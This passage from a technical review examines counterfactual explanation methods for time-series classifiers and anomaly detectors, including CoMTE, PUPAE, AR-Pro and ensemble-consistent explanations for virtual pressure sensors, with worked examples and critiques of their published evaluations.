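When CoMTE appeared, the popular tools for explaining a single decision were LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses around the input, and SHAP divides the decision among the inputs with a formula from game theory. Both produce feature attributions. Ates and colleagues compared CoMTE with them on four data sets:

| Data set | Samples | Series per sample | What the classifier has to recognise |
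|---|---|---|---|
| HPAS | 617 | 839 | six kinds of artificial fault, or none |
| Cori | 9,216 | 819 | which of six programs is running |
| Taxonomist | 4,728 | 563 | which of 11 programs is running |
| NATOPS | 360 | 24 | which of six hand signals a person is making |

Only HPAS involves faults, so most of this evidence concerns the explanation of classifiers in general.

Faithfulness was tested on classifiers that used only five to nine metrics, by checking whether the explanations included the metrics each classifier used. CoMTE and SHAP explanations included only metrics that the classifier used, while LIME explanations sometimes included metrics that it ignored. CoMTE could hardly have failed this test, because swapping an ignored metric leaves the probability unchanged, so keeping that swap does not help the search.

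For robustness, they compared each sample x with its nearest neighbours in the training data:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\max_{x_j\in N_k(x)}\frac{\lVert \xi(x)-\xi(x_j)\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x_j\rVert_2}$$

The explanation ξ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the included metrics. A low value of the robustness measure means that similar samples get similar explanations, and CoMTE had the lowest values of the three methods. However, the measure doesn't cover the borrowed healthy traces, so two explanations with the same metrics count as identical even if their traces look quite different.

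CoMTE's explanations were also much shorter. For the memory leak, it named two metrics, whereas SHAP returned 187 features. Part of this gap arose because neither LIME nor SHAP could take time series directly, so both had to explain 11 summary statistics for each metric, more than 9,000 in all. CoMTE usually needed fewer than three metrics, but sometimes as many as ten. When Ates and colleagues applied the swaps for one misclassified run to other runs with the same error, the swaps corrected over 40% of those runs on average.

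Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) later found failures that the guarantee should rule out. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, they ran CoMTE on 100 cases from each of four data sets and counted 10, 5, 3 and 0 invalid counterfactuals. Three of the four data sets have only one series per sample, so CoMTE could only replace that series with the neighbour's. The failures may come from the software, a public library run with its default settings. Whatever the cause, borrowed counterfactuals need the same final check with the detector as computed ones.

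### "Like that day, except for a spike"

CoMTE shows an operator two traces, and the operator has to work out how they differ. *PUPAE* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for single time series that describes the difference in words. Its explanations take the form "the anomaly would be like normal stretch A if not for corruption B."

Der and colleagues chose this form because practitioners already use it. They interviewed experts in fields including cardiology and entomology, read reports of anomalies, and quoted five examples, such as "like ATMs 1 and 2, except for a large spike". They call the pattern nearly universal, but five quotations can't establish that, and the paper doesn't count the reports that put things differently. The examples show that people in several fields find the form natural, but not that such sentences help operators make better decisions.

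To find A, PUPAE takes the stretch of normal data nearest to the anomaly. To find B, it tries eight repairs on the anomaly:

- stretching or shrinking it by up to 20%
- ignoring part of it
- shifting its features locally in time
- smoothing it
- reversing it in time
- turning it upside down
- removing a linear trend
- rescaling the parts before and after a jump separately

For every repair and setting, it computes the improvement ratio

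$$I=\frac{d(\hat a,n)}{d(a,n)}$$

where a is the anomaly, â the repaired anomaly and n the normal stretch. The repair with the lowest ratio wins, and B is whatever that repair removed. In recordings of feeding insects, for example, one anomaly lay 8.7 from its nearest normal stretch, and removing a slight upward trend cut this to 0.93, a ratio of 0.11. Some repairs need a handicap. Ignoring data tends to make two series look closer, so PUPAE adds a penalty that grows with the length of the ignored part. It calls that part a spike if its mean is well above the rest, a dropout if it is well below, and noise otherwise.

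The date of A is part of the explanation. If an anomalous Monday looks most like 25 December with a spike, the operator learns that demand also followed a holiday pattern. B can help the operator decide whom to send. Der and colleagues suggest that a power grid engineer might investigate spikes before dropouts, because lightning can cause a spike, whereas a dropout typically comes from a faulty sensor.

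PUPAE never queries the detector, so it explains how the data differ from normal data rather than why the detector raised an alarm. The two explanations are almost the same when the detector scores each stretch by its distance to the nearest normal one, because the distance after the repair is roughly the new anomaly score. If the detector is a neural network, finding out whether the alarm would have stopped requires running the detector on the repaired stretch.

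Der and colleagues tested PUPAE on 9,600 series, each with one artificial corruption. Their detector found 7,831 of the anomalies, and PUPAE named the right corruption for 84% of those. The results varied a lot by type:

| Corruption | Found by the detector | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed in time | 1,198 | 100% |
| Stretched or shrunk | 1,200 | 100% |
| Noisy throughout | 1,200 | 100% |
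| Linear trend | 996 | 99% |
| Upside down | 687 | 96% |
| Spike | 470 | 63% |
| Step | 1,173 | 57% |
| Locally warped | 907 | 44% |

The weak results for steps matter most for monitoring, since a burst pipe or a sensor slipping out of calibration can easily produce one. PUPAE often described a step as a trend, which might suggest slow wear when something had broken suddenly. The test also favoured PUPAE in some ways. Nearly every corruption had a matching repair, and Der and colleagues left out types that several repairs could explain. PUPAE can name only one corruption, and no series in the test had two at once.

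### Real traces, impossible machine

CoMTE guarantees that every trace in its counterfactual is real, but not that the traces could have occurred together. Suppose that in the memory-leak example, the alarmed run allocated 5,000 pages per second, about 20 MB, while free memory fell by 15 MB per second. The healthy run allocated 500 pages per second, about 2 MB, and no huge pages. The counterfactual combines the healthy run's allocations with the alarmed run's free memory, so free memory falls by 15 MB per second while programs allocate only 2 MB per second, which could not happen on a real computer.

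Sulem and colleagues objected in 2022 that swapping some series and keeping others can break the correlations between them, and Refoyo and Luengo repeat the objection in *Multi-SpaCE* (2025). This seems to me the most serious weakness of borrowing, because the whole case for borrowed readings is that they are possible.

How often an explanation breaks a relationship between metrics depends on the detector. The classifier in the memory-leak test computed its statistics for each metric separately, so its input did not show whether two metrics moved together. Ates and colleagues also explained an autoencoder, a neural network that scores its input by reconstruction error. It had missed a network fault, and CoMTE had to swap six network metrics before the autoencoder reported one. Changing the number of packets without changing the number of flits, the smaller units that make up a packet, had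 no effect because the autoencoder had learned that the two rise and fall together. Virtual sensors give similar protection because a broken relationship produces a residual. In both cases, the detector protects only against breaking relationships it has learned.

A broken correlation between signals can itself be the fault. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives an industrial example in which one signal went flat while another that normally moved with it kept changing, probably because a sensor was broken. Swapping in recorded normal data for one signal without checking that it fits the others could therefore clear one alarm but produce readings that an engineer would recognise as a different fault.

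Several recent methods copy only part of a trace. *TriShGAN* (2025) argues that swapping whole signals often changes parts that didn't need to change. *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025) starts with a window of two time steps in the part of the neighbour's record that most influenced the classifier. It copies all the series in that window and widens the window until the classifier's confidence is high enough. A genetic algorithm then looks for values inside the window that can stay as they were.

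Any mixture of two records has a join, either between sensors or between moments. Copying every sensor's series over the same window keeps the relationships between sensors intact there, but can leave a jump at the window's edges. Copying one sensor's whole trace avoids the jump but may break that sensor's relationships with the others.

Refoyo and Luengo let the search choose individual values from the neighbour and penalise mixtures that an autoencoder reproduces worse than the original series. This check is sensible for an ordinary classifier but weak for an alarm, because the original is already abnormal and a mixture can be just as abnormal without being penalised. It would be better to compare the mixture's error with the autoencoder's usual error on normal data. An engineer can also configure the search to swap closely linked metrics together, or show the complete healthy run next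 to the mixture. The complete run is certainly possible, though it may differ from the alarmed one in hundreds of metrics.

### Which records to borrow from

The nearest normal record isn't always the most useful. In the earlier example with three pressure sensors, A is broken and reads 44 m, while B and C read 50 m. The archive holds normal readings of (50, 50, 50) from a quiet night and (45, 46, 46) from a busy evening, when heavy demand lowered the pressure everywhere. The evening record is slightly nearer to the alarm, at a Euclidean distance of 5.7, compared with 6.0 for the night record.

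| Borrowed from | Sensors swapped | Result | Largest residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet night | A | 50, 50, 50 | 0 m | no |
| busy evening | A | 45, 50, 50 | 5 m | yes |
| busy evening | B and C | 44, 46, 46 | 2 m | no |

With the evening record, the shortest explanation consists of the two healthy sensors. Trying several neighbours, as CoMTE does, would include the quiet night, but CoMTE's loss would not favour the explanation from that night, because one swap and two swaps score equally well. If the archive held only busy evenings, the right explanation would be unavailable. Borrowing only from hours with similar demand would help, provided the archive has enough of them.

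The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* notes that methods of this kind can do worse when the data cover too few conditions, and that they favour common patterns over rare ones. This is a problem for a plant that has just changed its equipment or schedule, because the old records no longer describe how it runs. The method of Paredes Cetina and colleagues returns no explanation if the classifier isn't confident about any neighbour, which is better for an operator than a comparison with data from the wrong season.

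Records labelled normal can also be flawed. Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025), in *UniCoMTE*, adapted CoMTE to heart traces and asked seven clinicians to rate the results. The average was 3.69 out of 5, but four explanations were mostly rated misleading. One included flat stretches from another record, probably caused by a detached electrode, even though the team had already removed 821 nearly flat records. Another corrected one heart defect but introduced a different one. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to poor recordings, inconsistent labels, and the use of segments from unrelated patients, and leave physiological constraints to future work. An industrial archive is likely to have similar problems, such as dead sensors and small leaks that nobody noticed at the time.

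Building explanations from recorded normal data requires storing that data. Sulem and colleagues object that access to the training set can take a lot of resources, particularly because detectors often split a long series into a very large number of windows. Ates and colleagues suggest keeping a random sample or grouping similar runs, which saves space but reduces coverage of rare conditions first. *What-If Explanations Over Time* lists one method, CFWoT, that edits stretches of a series without any training data, but the new readings may never have occurred.

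Some 2026 work still uses recorded data but no longer copies from it. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) gradually adjusts the readings towards examples of the wanted class, using a distance that tolerates shifts in time, so the result need not repeat any recorded pattern. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) warn that a neighbour whose pattern is misaligned in time can give an implausible result even when the decision changes, so they train a network to generate the alternative. They tested it only on single series, which have no correlations between sensors that the generated alternative could break.

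## Can a normal version of the readings be generated instead?

If the archive holds no suitable normal record to borrow from, a method can instead generate new readings that the detector accepts as normal. The methods differ mostly in how they keep these readings realistic.

### Adjusting the readings step by step

In 2022, Sulem and colleagues proposed a gradient method for time series. It divides the data into a context, which stays as it was, and a suspect stretch of ten time steps, which may change. Starting from the real readings, gradient descent reduces a sum of penalties. For a single sensor, and without the scaling constants, the sum is

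$$L=\bigl(s(x')-c\bigr)^+ +\lambda_1\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert x'-x\rVert_2+\lambda_T\sum_t|x'_{t+1}-x'_t|$$

The term with the anomaly score s promotes validity by penalising any score above a margin c. Sulem and colleagues set c to zero, so the search keeps lowering the score even after the alarm has stopped. The two terms with x′ − x keep the result close to the real readings. The last term adds up the jumps between successive readings, which favours smooth curves. For pressures of 50, 50, 56, 50 and 50 m, the jumps add up to 12 m. Lowering the spike to 52 m cuts the total to 4 m.

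The smoothness term helps only when normal data are smoother than abnormal data. This is true for a spike, but not for a sensor stuck at one value, which produces the smoothest series possible.

A variant of the method blurs the signal instead of choosing new values freely. For each reading, the search picks a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the reading to replace with a weighted average of those around it. An average can't fall outside the range of its inputs, so blurring never produces a negative pressure unless the window already contains one. For the same reason, it can't restore variation to a flat line.

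The third version needs no gradients and works with any detector. It ignores the suspect stretch and uses a probabilistic forecasting model to generate many possible continuations of the readings before it, then keeps those that the detector classifies as normal. These show what would normally have come next, but they may change the readings much more than is needed to get a normal classification.

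With dozens of sensors, changing all of them slightly makes an explanation unreadable. The sparse version gives each sensor i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and mixes new values z_i with the real ones:

$$x'_i=w_i z_i+(1-w_i)\,x_i$$

A penalty on the sum of the weights pushes most of them towards zero, and a sensor with zero weight keeps its real readings. In one example, Sulem and colleagues plotted four of a server's 38 metrics, and only one of the four was anomalous. The ordinary version changed all four, and the sparse version changed two.

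The server data have labels for the anomalous metrics, so Sulem and colleagues could check whether the sparse versions changed the right ones. With a detector called USAD, which scores reconstruction error, 61% to 68% of the changed metrics were anomalous. However, the sparse versions changed only 7% to 28% of the anomalous metrics, so a metric's absence from such an explanation is weak evidence that it was healthy. With another detector, NCAD, which compares a stretch of data with its context, only about one in five changed metrics was anomalous.

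### Why the method returns a set

Closeness and plausibility often conflict, so no single counterfactual is best by every criterion. Sulem and colleagues therefore return up to 100 alternatives. They collect every valid input the descent passes through and keep an evenly spaced selection. They plot the curves together, coloured by anomaly score, so a user can see, for example, how the score falls as a spike shrinks.

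These alternatives are stages of a single descent, so they can be more alike than the word "diverse" in the paper's title suggests. In the example with three pressure sensors, where A reads 44 m and B and C read 50 m, a descent that raises A would pass through 48, 49 and 50 m but would not produce the alternative of lowering B and C to 46 m, which also stops the alarm.

### What realism costs

Sulem and colleagues compared the versions on four public data sets. One of them, from Yahoo, has 367 real and synthetic series. The results with NCAD show the trade-off:

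| Version | Failure rate | Distance from the real readings | Distance from the typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 9.2% | 2.49 | 1.23 |
| Plain gradient | 17.4% | 1.54 | 0.78 |
| Forecasts | 56.6% | 6.06 | 0.27 |

The forecasts were the most realistic and also the furthest from what had happened. The failure rates don't all measure the same thing. A failure for the two gradient versions is an anomaly for which the search found no valid alternative, while a failure for the forecasts is a sample that the detector rejected. With a rejection rate of 56.6%, about 43 of every 100 sampled curves are still usable, so a user could well get an explanation from the forecasts more often than the table suggests.

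The realism scores are somewhat circular too. Two of the three measures, the distance from the forecasting model's median sample and the probability the model assigns to a curve, come from the model itself, so its own samples are unlikely to score badly on them. The forecasts came last on the third measure, smoothness, but the gradient versions include smoothness or something similar among their penalties. Sulem and colleagues used these indirect measures because judging realism directly takes expert knowledge of each domain.

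The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of version. On the server data, the plain gradient version failed for 42.9% of anomalies with NCAD and for none with USAD. Sulem and colleagues chose their settings using anomalies from the test data, and they report that tuning was harder with many sensors. An engineer who applies the method to a new plant will therefore probably see more failures at first.

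An operator can't tell whether an alarm is genuine from how easily the search finds a counterfactual. False alarms might be easier to explain, since a normal input that only just crossed the threshold should need little change, but the results don't show this consistently. Sulem and colleagues saw some sign of it with NCAD on performance data from internet companies, where the plain gradient version failed for 19.6% of true alarms but for no false ones. However, the blur version failed more often on false alarms (8.8%) than on true ones (3.9%), and the forecasts did about equally well on both. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* reports valid counterfactuals for 68% of both true and false alarms on a pump test rig.

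### Refilling only the flagged readings

*AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to generate realistic readings. This kind of model is trained to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. A model trained only on normal data produces normal-looking windows, but they are unrelated to the alarm being explained, so AR-Pro steers the model towards a repaired version of the window that set off the alarm.

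The method requires a detector whose score is a sum over the readings:

$$s(x)=\alpha_1(x)+\dots+\alpha_n(x)+\beta(x)$$

Here α_i is the share of reading i, and β is a remainder that belongs to no particular reading. Reconstruction error has this form, with each reading's squared error as its share and β = 0. Scores based on the logarithm of a probability often do too. The largest residual does not, so the score in the three-sensor example is now the sum of the squared residuals. With A at 44 m, the residuals are 6, 3 and 3 m, the shares are 36, 9 and 9, and the score is 54.

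A separate threshold for each share then decides which readings belong to the flagged region. If that threshold is 20, only A is flagged. Ji and colleagues want a repair to have four properties:

- The overall score is lower than before.
- Readings outside the flagged region still resemble the originals.
- The score of the flagged region is lower than before.
- The score of the remaining readings has not risen by more than a small tolerance.

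| Readings of A, B, C | Overall score | Score at A | Score at B and C | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 50, 50 (real) | 54 | 36 | 18 | |
| 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | resemblance |
| 47, 44, 50 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 | resemblance, no damage elsewhere |
| 45, 50, 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 | none |

The resemblance requirement rules out the network with no pressure anywhere. The repair to 47, 44 and 50 m improves the overall score and clears A, but only by moving the fault to B. The last row has all four properties, yet A is still 5 m from its predicted value, so the original detector, with its 2 m limit, would still raise an alarm. The overall score only has to fall, not drop below the alarm threshold, so validity has to be checked separately.

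The repair also depends on which readings are flagged. If the threshold for each share were 5 instead of 20, all three sensors would be flagged, and AR-Pro could replace the healthy readings along with the bad one. In their tests, Ji and colleagues set each threshold at the 90th percentile of that reading's scores in training, which flags roughly one ordinary reading in ten.

To generate the repair, AR-Pro works as follows:

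1. Start from a window of random noise.
2. Remove a little of the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Nudge the result in the direction that lowers a weighted sum of four penalties, one for each property.
4. Outside the flagged region, put back the real readings with a matching amount of noise added.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Because of step 4, the model generates readings only where the detector flagged a problem. It also fits them to the surrounding readings, since each round of noise removal works on the generated and real readings together. The penalties make the four properties more likely, but Ji and colleagues state that the procedure doesn't guarantee any of them.

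The tests on sensor data used three industrial data sets: SWaT, from a water treatment test plant, WADI, from a water distribution test network, and HAI, from a test bed for industrial control systems. They have between 51 and 127 signals. Ji and colleagues counted a repair as normal if its score passed a limit derived from the training data with 95% confidence, and compared AR-Pro with a diffusion model that had no guidance:

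| Data set | Unguided repairs that passed | Guided repairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 8% | 86% |
| WADI | 0% | 100% |
| HAI | 0% | 100% |
| Mean | 2.67% | 95.33% |

The large difference shows that the steering works. But the guidance lowers the detector's score, and the test measures that same score, so the result is not evidence that an engineer would find the repaired readings believable.

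The weak point was how closely the generated readings resembled the originals. Ji and colleagues built two detectors from the first few layers of the language models GPT-2 and Llama-2 and trained them on the sensor data. With the GPT-2 detector, guidance increased the distance between generated and original readings outside the flagged region on all three data sets, by between 22% and 54%. With the Llama-2 detector, this distance also increased on SWaT, but it fell to almost zero on WADI and HAI.

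In the two cases behind that last result, the score of the flagged region also changed by 0.000 on average, so the repairs hardly improved the region as measured by the detector. They still count as an improvement in the paper's comparison because the unguided repairs made the region worse.

Ji and colleagues also varied the weights of the four penalties and found little effect and no consistent trend. They take this as a sign that the method needs little tuning, but it could equally mean that the individual penalties matter less than the refilling, which happens whatever the weights are. For sensor data, guidance added under two seconds to the median repair time, bringing it to about 12 seconds, which is short enough for an operator to wait.

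### Choosing the sensors before the search

A simpler way to keep an explanation short is to decide before the search begins which sensors may change. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* selects the signals whose reconstruction error stays high through almost the whole window, then uses gradient descent to change only those. The tests used the pump rig (8 signals) and a truck in the field (11 signals).

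Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami, in *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network* (2025), apply the same idea to a detector that learns which sensors move together and forecasts each sensor's readings partly from those of its neighbours. They select the two sensors with the highest anomaly scores and one sensor connected to them. Two of the three researchers work at a truck manufacturer, but their tests used the water data sets SWaT and WADI.

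| Data | Valid, all sensors free | Valid, selected sensors only | Sensors changed, all free | Sensors changed, selected only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump rig | 72% | 67% | 100% | 16% |
| Truck | 93% | 99% | 99% | 17% |
| SWaT | 90% | 97% | 77% | 5% |
| WADI | 51% | 57% | 16% | 1% |

Restricting the search made the explanations much shorter and, in three of the four cases, more often valid. An unrestricted search can make all the same changes, so in principle it should do at least as well. Shi and colleagues attribute its lower validity in those cases to gradient descent, which spreads changes over all the sensors and so can run out of steps before the alarm stops.

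The selection can also rule out every valid counterfactual. When Shi and colleagues tried a different graph-based detector on SWaT, selection cut the share of valid counterfactuals from 99.8% to 13.8%. With their main detector, allowing only the highest-scoring sensor to change gave a valid result for 42% of SWaT anomalies, so changing one sensor was often not enough to turn off the alarm.

They credit the graph with finding better sensors, but their results support this only weakly. On SWaT, the top two sensors plus a graph neighbour gave 97.4% valid results, compared with 95.7% for the top three sensors. On WADI, the top three sensors did slightly better. Most of the benefit seems to come from selecting a few sensors, rather than from using the graph to select them.

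In one SWaT anomaly, an attacker forced a flow meter to read zero, and a pump switched off as a result. The counterfactual raised both signals. It identified the right part of the plant but did not show which signal had gone wrong first.

The flat signal mentioned in the previous section comes from the truck data. The generated readings restored its movement and raised its median correlation with its usual partner signal to 0.93, close to the 0.99 of normal operation. The autoencoder provided this pattern, because only readings that followed the partner signal would give a low reconstruction error. A smoothness penalty alone could not have restored the correlation.

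Showing the operator the autoencoder's reconstruction of the anomalous window takes even less computation. On the pump rig and the truck, the reconstruction was always valid but changed every signal. Shi and colleagues tried the equivalent with their graph-based detector on WADI, and it was valid for only 0.2% of anomalies.

### Log entries and pictures

A computer log is a sequence of events, and one kind of event cannot be gradually changed into another. *Achieving Counterfactual Explanation for Sequence Anomaly Detection* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore removes entries instead of generating new ones. Its explanations take the form "without these three entries, there would have been no alarm".

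Cheng and colleagues explain detectors that turn a sequence of 20 entries into a point and raise an alarm if the point lies too far from the centre of the normal sequences. They train a second network to mark each entry as "keep" or "remove". Training rewards this network when the kept entries lie near the centre and the removed ones lie far from it, and when the removed entries are few and mostly consecutive. Without the requirement on the removed entries, the network's accuracy at finding the anomalous entries collapsed.

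The tests used logs from two supercomputers and simulated records of office staff, some of them malicious insiders. All three data sets have labels for individual entries. Cheng and colleagues compared the network's marks with these labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of marked entries that were anomalous with the share of anomalous entries that the network marked. For their main detector, the scores were 99%, 95% and 95%.

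The 99% is less remarkable than the other two scores because 86% of the entries in that data set's anomalous sequences were anomalous, so marking every entry would score about 92%. In the other two data sets, at most 15% of such entries were anomalous, and the best competing method for the same detector scored 78% and 73%.

Cheng and colleagues tuned the method on thousands of labelled sequences from each data set, which many operators won't have. Removing entries also can't explain an alarm about a missing entry, such as the completion message from a nightly backup. That would require a counterfactual that adds the entry.

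In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026) train a generator to turn each anomalous image into several normal versions. Training penalises unrealistic images, unnecessary changes, scores above the target, and versions that are too alike. The last penalty makes the versions differ in kind, which the stages of a single descent need not do.

In a test with coloured digits, the normal data were pink digits of any value and the digit one in any colour. A green seven is abnormal, and the generator shows that it can become normal by turning pink or by turning into a one. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the detector, can show that the bar of the seven is out of place but not that the colour is wrong.

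The generated pictures can also show that a detector relies on the wrong features. Liznerski and colleagues explained three detectors for which ships were the normal class. For two of them, the generated pictures often kept the foreground object and changed only the background, yet the detectors accepted them as normal. Those detectors were relying largely on the water. A harbour camera using such a detector might raise no alarm for a strange floating object.

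Not all the generated pictures were valid. For the coloured digits and the ships, the detectors scored them close to real normal images, but for plain digits and high-resolution animal photographs, the detectors still scored some as abnormal.

Liznerski and colleagues found their method of little value when applied to manufacturing defects, such as a scratch on a metal part. It repaired the defects in the images correctly, but they thought the reason for the alarm was already clear. Ji and colleagues disagree, suggesting that an inexperienced worker may not understand a subtle flaw in a circuit board even after seeing where it is. A repaired image can help that worker only if the rest of the board stays the same. Unguided diffusion turned one board around and deleted a printed label from another, while AR-Pro preserved these details.

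Almost all of AR-Pro's repaired images passed as normal, but on one of the two image collections this is weak evidence that the repairs worked, because the main detector could barely tell normal images from anomalous ones there. Its average AUROC was 0.547, where 0.5 is guessing.

### Changing concepts, and learning to explain in one pass

The methods described so far in this section were tested on anomaly detectors. Two recent methods have been tested only on general time-series classifiers, but both address problems that also arise in monitoring systems.

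One problem, which borrowed traces share, is that a changed curve doesn't show whether the difference that matters lies in its strength, its level or its rhythm. *ConceptCF*, from July 2026, changes those properties directly. One of its variants splits a signal into six concepts:

$$x=\text{trend}\cdot t+\text{level}+\text{scale}\cdot(\text{slow part}+\text{variability}\cdot\text{fast part})$$

A genetic algorithm looks for a small set of concept changes that gives a different decision. It changes a single number for trend, level or scale, but substitutes a whole sequence from the training data for each of the other three concepts, so the method still partly reuses recorded data. The search starts from the nearest recorded example of another class and never discards its best result, so it always returns a valid counterfactual.

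In an example using a phone's motion data, the classifier would have returned "sitting" instead of "walking" if the scale had been lower and the level different. The equivalent for a pump might be "there would have been no alarm if the vibration had been a third weaker", which a maintenance engineer could use.

On five data sets, ConceptCF changed between one and two of the six concepts on average, and the paper ranks it first for sparsity. That ranking compares different units, since it counts concepts for ConceptCF but single readings or stretches of readings for its competitors. A change of scale counts as one concept but can alter every reading in the window. The paper argues that concepts make explanations easier to understand, but leaves testing this with users to future work. ConceptCF also handles only one signal at a time, so it cannot yet explain a broken relationship between two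 sensors.

Most of the methods above are also slow when a fault sets off hundreds of alarms at once, because they start a new search for every alarm. Li and colleagues use policy learning to do the searching in advance. An autoencoder first compresses each series into a short list of numbers. A network called the actor then produces a changed list, the autoencoder expands it into a new series, and the classifier labels the result. The actor's reward is 1 for the desired label and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for moving far from the original.

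A reward that is only 0 or 1 doesn't show the actor how to improve its proposal, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The critic's prediction changes smoothly with the proposal, so the actor can follow its gradient. The classifier only has to return labels, which would suit a detector that a vendor runs. After training, one pass through the actor and the autoencoder produces an explanation.

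On 13 data sets, the method had high validity and scored well on three measures of plausibility. It changed the series more in total than methods that edit only part of a series, but it avoided extreme changes at any single moment. Its speed advantage grew with the number of series to explain.

This method would be harder to apply to an alarm system than to a classifier. The actor learns from many examples of the class it has to change, and for a detector those examples are anomalies, which are rare. ConceptCF is less affected because it needs only normal records to start from. The actor would also learn the detector's decisions as they were during training. If an engineer later moved the alarm threshold, the actor would keep proposing readings for the old one, and the only way to notice would be to run the detector on each proposal.

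## How is an alarm explained when many detectors share the same sensors?

Most of the methods so far explain one detector at a time. A water utility that builds a virtual sensor for every pressure sensor has one detector per sensor. Each detector checks its own sensor's reading and uses the other sensors' readings as inputs, so one broken sensor can set off several detectors. In the three-sensor example, A reads 44 m, B and C read 50 m, and all three residuals exceed the 2 m threshold.

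Separate explanations for these detectors can conflict, because a change that clears one alarm can make another worse. One way to clear A's alarm is to lower C's reading from 50 m to 42 m, which brings the prediction for A down to 46 m. But B's detector also uses C's reading, so its prediction would fall from 47 m to 43 m and its residual would grow from 3 m to 7 m.

### One change that silences every detector

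In 2022, Artelt and colleagues proposed looking for a single change that satisfies all the detectors together, which they call an ensemble-consistent explanation. For virtual sensors, this means that every residual has to be within the threshold after the change. The table compares some candidates for the example, counting each altered reading both as an observation and as an input:

| Readings of A, B, C | Residuals at A, B, C | Total change | Detectors still in alarm |
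|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 50, 50 (real) | 6, 3, 3 | 0 m | all three |
| 48, 50, 50 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 m | none |
| 44, 46, 46 | 2, 1, 1 | 8 m | none |
| 44, 44, 48 | 2, 2, 4 | 8 m | C's |
| 44, 42, 50 | 2, 5, 7 | 8 m | B's and C's |

Raising A by 4 m is the smallest change that stops the alarm from A's own detector. It also raises the predictions for B and C from 47 m to 49 m, which stops their alarms, so it is the smallest change that works for all three.

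The last three rows leave A unchanged and each require 8 m of total change. All three silence A's detector, but the joint requirement rules out the two lopsided ones because B and C must also agree with each other. It also rules out lowering B by 1 m, the smallest change that silences B's detector, because A's detector would still be in alarm.

### Earlier readings and present observations

The table treats a sensor's reading as a single number. In the real detector, each virtual sensor predicts the present reading from the average of the other sensors' last three readings. The published formula changes only those earlier readings and holds the present observations fixed:

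$$\min_{x',\,\xi}\ d(x,x')+\lambda\sum_i \xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad |f_i(x')-y_i|\le\tau+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0\quad\text{for every } i$$

Here x denotes the earlier readings, x′ their altered version, f_i the prediction for sensor i, y_i that sensor's current observation and τ the threshold. The slack variable ξ_i is the amount by which sensor i's residual may still exceed τ. Suppose for now that every slack is zero.

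If A has been broken for a while, the earlier readings are 44, 50 and 50 m, the same as the present ones. Each detector then sets the same condition as when it was considered alone:

- For A's detector, B and C must fall by at least 8 m in total.
- For B's detector, A and C must rise by at least 2 m in total.
- For C's detector, A and B must rise by at least 2 m in total.

Because B and C have to fall, A has to rise to compensate, and adding the last two conditions shows that it must rise by at least 6 m. The smallest change is therefore +6 m at A and −4 m at each of B and C, a total of 14 m. The predictions become 46, 48 and 48 m, each exactly 2 m from the observed values. Minimising squared changes gives the same answer.

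A still has the largest change, so an operator looking for the biggest bar on a chart will find the broken sensor. But the altered readings (50, 46, 46) don't describe a healthy network. If the sensors showed those values now, A would differ from the mean of the others by 4 m and its detector would raise an alarm. The altered readings are valid only as a history to compare with the present observations.

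The margin also depends on the size of the fault. If A read 47 m instead of 44 m, the smallest change would lower B and C by 1 m each and leave A unchanged. In this example, A stands out only when its error is more than twice the threshold.

Timing matters for a similar reason. When A first fails, its earlier readings are still good, and the bad ones enter the three-step average one by one:

| Bad readings in A's average | A's average | Change at A | Change at B and at C |
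|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 m | none | −4 m |
| 1 | 48 m | +2 m | −4 m |
| 2 | 46 m | +4 m | −4 m |
| 3 | 44 m | +6 m | −4 m |

A technician following the explanation of the first alarm would check the two healthy sensors, and A would stand out only from the fourth alarm onward. This does little harm if the fault persists and the operator waits a few time steps. Shifting a sensor's earlier readings and its current observation by the same amount avoids the problem. The answer is then +4 m at A in every row, and a 3 m error gives +1 m at A alone.

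### When the detectors can't all be satisfied

Slack variables let the solver return an answer when no permitted change clears every alarm. Suppose a technician checked B and C yesterday, so an engineer forbids any change to them. A's prediction depends only on B and C, and the observation is fixed, so A's detector stays in alarm whatever happens to A's earlier readings. The solver would find no solution without slack, but with it can still return the best change for the other detectors, which is to raise A by 2 m. The 4 m of slack left at A's detector also shows where the trusted readings are inconsistent with the observation.

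The penalty λ is the price of each metre of slack. With all three sensors free to change again, the answer depends on it as follows:

| λ | Change at A, B, C | Detectors still in alarm |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | all three |
| between 1 and 3 | +2, 0, 0 | A's |
| above 3 | +6, −4, −4 | none |

A large enough λ gives an exact solution here, which the squared penalty in the formula of Wachter and colleagues does not. If λ is too small, the explanation can look tidy but still leave an alarm on. Showing the remaining slack next to the explanation, or at least checking that it is zero, guards against this.

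The joint problem stays convex for any number of detectors if the virtual sensors are linear, but this is not guaranteed if they are neural networks. The graph-based detector of Shi and colleagues uses the largest scaled residual of any sensor as its anomaly score, so its counterfactuals also have to bring every sensor's scaled residual below the alarm threshold, and many of them failed to do this on WADI.

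### The test with 434 faulty sensors

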